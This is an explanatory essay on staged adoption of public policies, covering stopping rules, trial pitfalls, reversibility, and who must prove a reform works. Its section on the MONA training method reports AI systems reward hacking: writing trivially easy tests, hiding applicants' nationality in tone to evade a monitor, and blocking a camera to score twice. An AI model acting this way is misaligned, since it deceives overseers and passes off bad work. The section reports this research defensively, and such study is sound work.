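Analysts should decide before each stage what would make them stop, because repeated checks otherwise make false successes more likely. If a policy has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing one. An analyst who tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result has a 14% chance of finding an effect. With ten tests, the chance is 19%. One remedy is to require a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five tests, which keeps the overall chance at 5%.

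Stopping early for success also exaggerates the benefit, because the analyst tends to stop when luck is on the policy's side.

The Swiss researchers fixed their target of 2,000 cases before receiving any employment data and registered their analysis plan in March 2023, so they couldn't choose the sample size that gave the best result. This matters because the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Adding the 46 other complete cases raises it only to 0.048.

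A stopping rule also has to allow for how slowly a policy works. The two Swiss groups had nearly the same employment throughout the first year, and the gap opened later. A rule to stop after twelve months without a gain would have ended the trial too early. Signs of serious harm can justify stopping sooner and on weaker evidence, because continuing would expose more people to the harm. In refugee placement, a jump in the number of people asking to leave their canton might be such a sign.

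The rule should specify the outcomes, the dates of the checks, the thresholds and the person who has to act on them. It should also specify what happens to people already in the programme. Who has to prove that the policy has met each condition is a separate decision.

### What small trials miss

A small trial can show a large benefit when the policy only moves jobs from one person to another. Suppose 100 young people in a town are looking for work, and 50 jobs are available. A programme coaches 50 of the young people, and 30 of those coached find work, compared with 20 of the other 50. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but 50 people would have found work without the programme too.

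In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this in France. They randomly set the share of eligible young jobseekers offered intensive help in each of 235 local areas at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who weren't. But the jobseekers who weren't offered help did worse than similar people in areas without the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

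The Swiss trial could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Separate quotas stopped the two groups from competing for places in a canton, but not for jobs there. If a refugee placed by the algorithm took a hotel job that a refugee in the other group would have got, the results would show a gain for one group and a loss for the other. With only 2,000 cases over three and a half years, this probably happened rarely. A stepped expansion could test for this by varying the share of refugees placed by the algorithm from canton to canton, although 26 cantons would give much less precise estimates than 235 areas.

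Expansion could also increase the benefit. The trial's separate quotas limited the algorithm to half of the available places. With all of them, it could find better matches.

Another risk is that the organisation that runs the full programme will run it less well than the one that ran the trial. Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2018 on a trial in 192 Kenyan schools, some of which received an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where an international charity managed these teachers, but didn't rise where the government managed them on the same type of contract. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The government's programme had met political opposition and paid its teachers late.

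A pilot of any new policy should therefore include some sites run by the staff who would run it permanently. The Swiss trial did well on this because the government's own placement officers handled the cases as part of their normal work.

Some harms appear only after a pilot would have ended. Tennessee offers free preschool to children from poor families, and oversubscribed sites allocated places by lottery. Kelley Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 children who had entered these lotteries. Those offered places were ahead at the end of the preschool year, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than those who had lost the lottery. Results from a one-year pilot would have supported expansion. The researchers detected the later harm only because they kept the random comparison group and followed it for years.

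### When an untried action becomes the better one

Once a government fully adopts a policy, it receives data only about what that policy does. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can hide a better option indefinitely. A shop that stocks ten sandwiches a day and sells all ten can't learn from its sales whether it could have sold fifteen, however often it updates its forecast.

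The loss can grow quickly. Suppose a job centre trains drivers, and 100 of them find work every month. If it trained plumbers instead, only 90 would find work at first. But the shortage of plumbers gets worse each month that none are trained, so one more could find work than the month before. After ten months, as many plumbers as drivers could find work, and after that, more could. The job centre would not see this change in its data, which would still show 100 drivers finding work every month.

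Parikh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss in a case of this form, compared with the best plan that switches at the right time:

$$\text{loss}\;\ge\;D\Big(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\Big)^2-\frac{D}{4}$$

Here $D$ is the monthly improvement in the untried action, $T_0$ is the month it catches up, and $T$ is the last month, counting from 0. With $D=1$, $T_0=10$ and $T=50$, the job centre forgoes at least 420 jobs, about 8% of the 5,100 it achieves. With $T=100$ instead, it forgoes at least 2,070.

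Updating the model from the policy's own data is enough when those data reveal the cause of the change. If demand for sandwiches falls, the shop sees unsold ones and can work out that it should order fewer. But if demand rises above the ten it stocks, the shop sells out and can't tell a small rise from a large one.

To detect a change of the second kind, someone has to try an action that the model doesn't recommend. There are two ways to do this. *Continuous exploration* may try such actions on anyone at any time, with no end date. A *bounded experiment* fixes the participants, the dates and the random assignment in advance, and uses the simulator to keep the expected cost within a budget.

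Parikh and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The best approach depended on the cost of a mistake and on how many machines a change in demand affected.

- When unsold stock cost little, no approach improved on the original policy by more than about 3%.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at few machines, updating from the policy's own data did best. Where those data didn't show the change directly, it gained 12–18% at all but the slowest speed of change. Exploration did worse than the original policy.
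- When mistakes were expensive and an unseen rise in demand reached many machines, the experiment typically gained 72%, compared with 51% for updating alone. Two standard methods of exploration gained 50% and 35%.

Experiments have the clearest advantage over exploration when nothing has changed. In that case, with expensive mistakes, one exploration method lost 16–30% of the original policy's value and the other lost 87–96%, because both kept trying bad orders. The experiment lost about 2%, close to what the simulator had predicted. Exploration had an advantage when changes were widespread but very slow. Across the 25 scenarios with expensive mistakes and widespread change, an exploration method came first in 8 and the experiments came first in 16.

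The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a test and for estimating its cost, but not for choosing among tests, since randomly chosen ones did about as well. An agency that doubts its simulator can therefore still use it to budget for an experiment, as long as the estimated costs are roughly right.

These results come from one simulated business, and the theory assumes that what happens to one unit doesn't affect another. That assumption is reasonable for vending machines that are far apart, but it didn't hold for the French jobseekers. The experiments that Parikh and colleagues recommend would need to use Crépon's design before a job centre could rely on them.

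The same lesson applies to refugee placement. If Switzerland placed everyone by algorithm, it would soon have no recent data on how, say, young Turkish men fare in cantons where the algorithm never sends them. If a factory there began hiring, the change might take years to show up in the data, or never show up. Placing a small share of refugees at random would keep that data current. The harm to them would be modest, since most of them would have been placed at random under quotas without the algorithm.

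### Reversible in law and reversible in fact

Boston could easily withdraw its timetable because no child had started school at the new time. A year later, the school board would have had the same legal power to change it, but parents would have changed jobs and paid for childcare, and going back would have disrupted them a second time.

A government can usually repeal a policy, but repeal doesn't undo the effects the policy has already had. A council that follows Forrester's advice can later vote to stop demolishing homes, but the vote won't replace those already demolished. Britain could legally have ended its tax relief on mortgage interest at any time, but people had bought houses expecting to receive it, and governments cut it in steps through the 1990s before abolishing it in 2000.

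Officials could switch off the refugee placement algorithm in a day, but refugees it had already placed would find it hard to move. Stanford University (2019), describing earlier research, explained that refugees with temporary protection could not move out of their assigned canton for their first five years in Switzerland. By then, many will have jobs, friends and children at school there. In the trial's comparison group, only 5.4% of cases had anyone living outside the original canton within three years.

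Ending a trial can change how the next person is treated, but it can't undo the effects on those refugees. This is a reason to keep the first stage small when a bad outcome would be severe. The risk was limited in Switzerland because refugees would otherwise have been assigned to a canton at random.

In the example at the start, adopting at once beats a perfect pilot only if cancelling a failed policy would limit the loss to less than 2. An agency can estimate this loss for its own policy before each stage by listing what it would have to restore, how long this would take and who would bear the cost. Staff are easy to overlook, but an agency that dismisses the officers who know the old procedure may be unable to go back even though the law allows it. Placing a small comparison group using the old procedure keeps some of those officers in practice.

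## Who must prove what before a policy is adopted

Before a government moves a policy to the next stage, somebody has to show that it should advance. People disagree about who that should be and whether good results are enough without an explanation for them.

A country has a million people in poverty. An optimiser returns a new schedule of benefit payments with the same total cost, and its model predicts that the number in poverty will fall to 900,000. Nobody can explain the schedule, which, for example, pays less to a single parent earning £150 a week than to one earning £120 or £180. Economists have found no mistake in the model and think the gain is about as likely to be real as not. If it is an artifact, they expect the schedule to push another 150,000 people into poverty.

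### The proposer must make the case

G. K. Chesterton wrote in 1929 that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road shouldn't remove it until he knows why someone put it there. On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the change, because existing arrangements may serve purposes that nobody has recorded. Perhaps the current benefit schedule pays the same amount over a wide range of earnings so that seasonal workers needn't report every change in their hours. An optimiser that counts only people in poverty would not measure the loss of this advantage.

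Karl Popper gave a more systematic version in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He thought that most social institutions had grown without a plan and that every reform has unwanted consequences. Reformers should therefore proceed in small steps, compare the results with what they expected, and avoid changes too complex for them to tell what caused what. Popper still favoured reform, and wanted it to start with the worst evils. He would probably have refused to adopt the benefit schedule nationally but welcomed a trial in a few towns.

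The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy, has several versions. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists declared in 1998 that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. If poverty counts as serious damage, the same reasoning could favour the new schedule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks.

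American law puts this kind of burden on government agencies. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), about a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and passengers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer reliably predict much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, and scrapped it.

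The US Supreme Court found this decision arbitrary. An agency has to examine the relevant data and explain satisfactorily how the facts support its choice, and judges may not supply a reason that the agency failed to give. NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone. A majority of the justices also held that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, because it ignored the difference between an automatic belt, which works unless someone detaches it, and an ordinary belt, which someone has to fasten.

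An agency that adopted the benefit schedule only because a model ranked it first would probably fail this test. But the agency would have to explain only why it chose the schedule, not why the schedule works. If poverty had fallen in a large trial, the agency would have a rational basis for its decision even if no economist understood the result. The duty applies to agencies but not to Congress, which could enact the schedule without explaining its choice.

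The US Supreme Court described a presumption against changing current policy when the agency's record doesn't justify the change. It added that an agency that withdraws a rule owes a fuller explanation than one that never acted. This favours the status quo, but the status quo can be unclear. In this case, the "current policy" was a rule that had not yet taken effect.

### The status quo is a policy too

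Bostrom and Ord argue in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that people often reject a change simply because it is a change. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group received. In that second group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service. The groups may have had somewhat different needs, but this pattern suggests that many customers favoured whatever they were used to.

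Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias that applies to anything that can vary by degrees. Their main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence.

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be good.
3. If the answer is again no, the person is claiming that neither a small rise nor a small fall would improve on the present level.
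4. Ask why. Only a few of the possible levels can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. If the person has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there are sometimes good reasons to leave a quantity as it is. Evolution may already have tuned it, as it probably has the size of the heart relative to the body. The cost of switching may exceed the gain, which could justify the United States in keeping its non-metric units. The possible losses from a change may be larger than the possible gains. Some ethical theories also give no weight to the benefit of creating different, better-off people.

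A benefit schedule contains many payments, but an analyst can reduce the choice to a single quantity $t$ by mixing the two schedules:

$$\text{payment}=\text{current}+t\,(\text{proposed}-\text{current})$$

Suppose the current schedule pays £100 at a given level of earnings and the proposed one pays £80. Setting $t$ to 0.1 gives £98, and setting it to −0.1 gives £102. An official who rejects both small changes has to explain why the current schedule is better than either. She might answer that governments have adjusted it for decades. That argument resembles the one from evolution and has a similar weakness. Evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not they make people happy, and politicians may have adjusted benefits to win votes rather than to reduce poverty.

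Even if she has no good answer, the test doesn't show that the optimiser is right. It suggests that some small change along this line would help, but that change could be in the opposite direction to the one proposed. If the predicted gain is an artifact, £102 might be better than £98. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the test is less decisive about large changes. A small move towards the proposed schedule could help even if the full move would go too far.

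Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to allow for complications such as switching costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned.

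The equivalent for benefits might begin with rising rents that threaten to push 100,000 people into poverty. The government adopts the new schedule, and the number of people in poverty stays at a million. When rents fall, few people would want to bring back the old schedule to stop that number from falling to 900,000. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks less poverty isn't worth the upheaval. It doesn't resolve doubts about whether the schedule would work as predicted, because the story assumes it does, just as the original assumes the therapy is safe and effective. By the time rents fall, the government would also have years of results that it lacked when it adopted the schedule.

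Bostrom and Ord's reasoning establishes that refusing a policy needs a defence too. If the gain is real, each year of delay needlessly leaves 100,000 people in poverty. They are hard to identify, so they can't protest as the losers from a bad reform can. The history behind the seatbelt case suggests that such losses can be large. In 1976 the US transport secretary suspended plans to require airbags or automatic belts because he expected public resistance, and instead proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor thought the demonstration unnecessary and issued a new rule. NHTSA estimated in 1980 that the devices would save about 9,000 lives a year once every car had them.

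### More evidence where more is at stake

Many officials take a more flexible view, on which the evidence required depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the government could reverse it. Let $p$ be the probability that the gain is real, $G$ the number of people the schedule would then lift out of poverty, and $L$ the number it would otherwise push into poverty. If the government can never cancel the schedule, adopting it does more good than harm on average when

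$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}=\frac{150{,}000}{250{,}000}=60\%$$

The economists' estimate of 50% is too low. But suppose the schedule would run for ten years if it worked, and the government could detect a failure and cancel it after one. A success would then spare people a million years of poverty in total, while a failure would add only 150,000. The threshold drops to

$$\frac{150{,}000}{1{,}150{,}000}\approx13\%$$

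so adopting the schedule is better than refusing it. A small trial might be better still, because of the option value of waiting for its results.

The number of people affected doesn't change the threshold. If the country were ten times larger, $G$ and $L$ would both be ten times larger, and the government would still need to be 60% confident before adopting the schedule permanently. The number does affect how much evidence is worth collecting. A £5 million trial would be wasteful for a scheme that affects 500 people but cheap for one that affects a million. Delay also does more harm when more people stand to gain, so high stakes are a reason to gather evidence quickly.

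British officials follow guidance of this kind in *The AQuA Book* (2025), published by the UK's Government Analysis Function to replace a 2015 edition. Someone independent of the analyst has to check every analysis, and the amount of checking should match the risk and complexity. Analyses need more checking if the method is new or the decision depends heavily on them, and may also need it if they greatly affect the public. All three factors apply to the benefit schedule. Ye and colleagues follow a similar principle in their proposed ladder of claims for simulated societies, which reserves the strictest audits for policy advice. The British guidance does not list reversibility as a factor, although it made the difference between 60% and 13% above.

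The guidance allows "black box" models, whose workings people can't see or easily understand. For these, the Government Analysis Function recommends relying more on experts to check the outputs, along with automatic tests for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews. These checks can catch gross errors, but experts might doubt a good schedule just because it looks strange, as Go commentators doubted AlphaGo's move 37.

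If departments can't reduce a high risk of error, they also have to consider abandoning the analysis or passing the risk to someone else. If they go ahead, the official who commissioned the analysis should fully understand the risk. None of these rules requires anyone to explain the schedule to the people whose payments it changes.

### Reasons that people can contest

The philosopher Rainer Forst argues that everyone has a basic right to justification, which entitles them to ask for reasons for the rules that bind them. On a strict reading, a benefit office that cuts a mother's payment by £20 owes her a reason she can examine and dispute, however much the new payment schedule reduces poverty overall. On this view, a government without such a reason treats her as a means of improving a statistic.

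A 2020 Dutch ruling, the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, partly supports this position. It concerned SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud that could link 17 categories of records, including those on work, tax, property and housing. SyRI gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable signs. People who scored above a threshold could become the subject of a "risk report", which marked them for possible investigation.

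The government kept the warning signs SyRI used secret so that people couldn't change their behaviour to avoid them. It told the judges that the model was a simple decision tree, but they had no way to check. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and held that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

The judges found it unacceptable that neither they nor the people affected could verify how the model worked. The government had no duty to tell people about a risk report, and the judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against one. The judges also could not rule out bias against poor people or immigrants. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the law required no independent review before each project. The judges ruled that the law behind SyRI violated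 the right to private life and had no binding effect. In April of that year, the government announced that it did not plan to appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

The SyRI ruling requires less than Forst's principle does. The Hague District Court suggested that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy, and it didn't order the government to release the model. A benefit schedule would normally be public, so a claimant could look up her payment and appeal if the office had miscalculated it. But she couldn't challenge the reason for the dip at £150, because nobody knows it. The court didn't have to decide whether a public rule is acceptable when nobody knows the reasons for it.

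Opponents of such a strict requirement can argue that it would leave people in poverty, many of whom might prefer the money to an explanation. One possible compromise is to publish the evidence that the schedule works and let claimants challenge that evidence, so that a good trial could count as a reason.

### Where the verdicts part

The four views disagree most clearly when the government has one kind of evidence without the other.

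| View | Model's prediction only | Long trial confirms the gain, but nobody can explain it | Convincing explanation, but no trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer must make the case | Refuse, or try it in a few towns | Expand in steps | Try it in a few towns |
| The status quo needs a defence too | Adopt if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss | Adopt | Adopt if the explanation makes success likely enough |
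| Evidence should match the stakes | Run a trial, or adopt if cancelling is easy | Adopt | Run a smaller trial |
| People must be able to contest the reasons | Refuse | Refuse, on the strict reading | Adopt, with a right of appeal |

If there is only a prediction, the first three views could all lead to a trial. Someone who counts the victims of delay would want a short one, while a follower of Popper might insist on several rounds. Once a trial succeeds, only the strict requirement for reasons still blocks the schedule. If there is an explanation but no trial, that requirement becomes one of the easiest to satisfy, because a plausible account of why the schedule should work would give claimants something to dispute, even though it could be wrong.

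### An optimiser that needs approval first

Developers can also build a burden of proof into an optimiser's training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method developed at Google DeepMind to stop AI systems from learning harmful plans that their overseers fail to recognise. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a program can learn early steps that pay off later in ways nobody intended. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

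$$\text{ordinary training: maximise } r_{\text{now}}+\text{expected later rewards}$$

$$\text{MONA: maximise } r_{\text{now}}+\text{approval}$$

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be, made without observing its results. The program therefore has no incentive to learn a step whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

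- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write very easy tests, so it earned high rewards for bad code. With MONA it earned lower rewards, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether income exceeded expenses did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, its score was about the best possible without using nationality.
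- **Moving boxes.** In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice. With MONA it did not.

The protection depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the model soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone. An official who approves each step of a policy because a simulator predicts good results would lose most of the protection in the same way, since the optimiser could again exploit the simulator's errors.

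MONA's main drawback is that it also rules out good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. They accept this drawback because people can't reliably tell such discoveries from artifacts. Their experiments on three tasks demonstrate MONA's benefit but don't measure how often it would lose a valuable discovery.

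Developers can adjust this trade-off by letting the program plan a few steps ahead before approval takes over, which tends to improve its performance but gives it more room to cheat. In the grid world, when the approval was unreliable, the program had to plan ahead to finish the task, and some settings still avoided cheating. The overseer could also delegate approval to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the results. More strategies would then pass, but traders might correctly predict that a trick would earn a high reward without noticing that it was a trick.

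In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and developers could usually detect and fix this kind of cheating. They intended it for much more capable systems. MONA also doesn't prevent a single action from wrongly earning a high reward. An overseer could approve each step of a planner that revises taxes every year, like the one in "The AI Economist". But adopting a whole benefit schedule at once is a single step, so MONA would help only if officials judged the schedule themselves instead of rewarding its simulated effect on poverty.

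### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are at least partly factual. People who think the proposer should bear the burden tend to expect hidden purposes in existing arrangements, and a government can look for these by interviewing claimants and benefit staff. It can also study how quickly it would notice a rise in poverty and how long it would take to restore the old payments. The probability that an unexplained policy works is harder to estimate, but a record of how earlier optimised policies performed would help. The Government Analysis Function already tells British departments to publish a list of their most important models at least once a year. Departments could add each model's predictions and the actual results to that list.

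Other disputes would survive complete agreement on the facts. Suppose someone gives $k$ times as much weight to a person whom the schedule pushes into poverty as to one whom it lifts out. The threshold for adopting the schedule permanently becomes

$$p>\frac{kL}{G+kL}$$

With $k=1$ this is 60%, as before, and with $k=2$ it is 75%. Two officials who both put the probability at 70% could therefore reach opposite decisions. A common reason for choosing a higher $k$ is the belief that a government is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open whether there are other moral limits, so the reversal test can't settle whether that belief is right.

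A demand for an explanation can reflect either kind of disagreement. One critic may want an explanation because unexplained policies could stop working when conditions change, while another thinks claimants are owed reasons whatever the results. Officials can tell which by asking each critic, before the trial starts, what result would change their mind. If the first critic names one, such as a gain that lasts through a recession, officials can design the trial to look for it. No trial result can settle the second critic's objection, which requires a political decision about what the government owes claimants.
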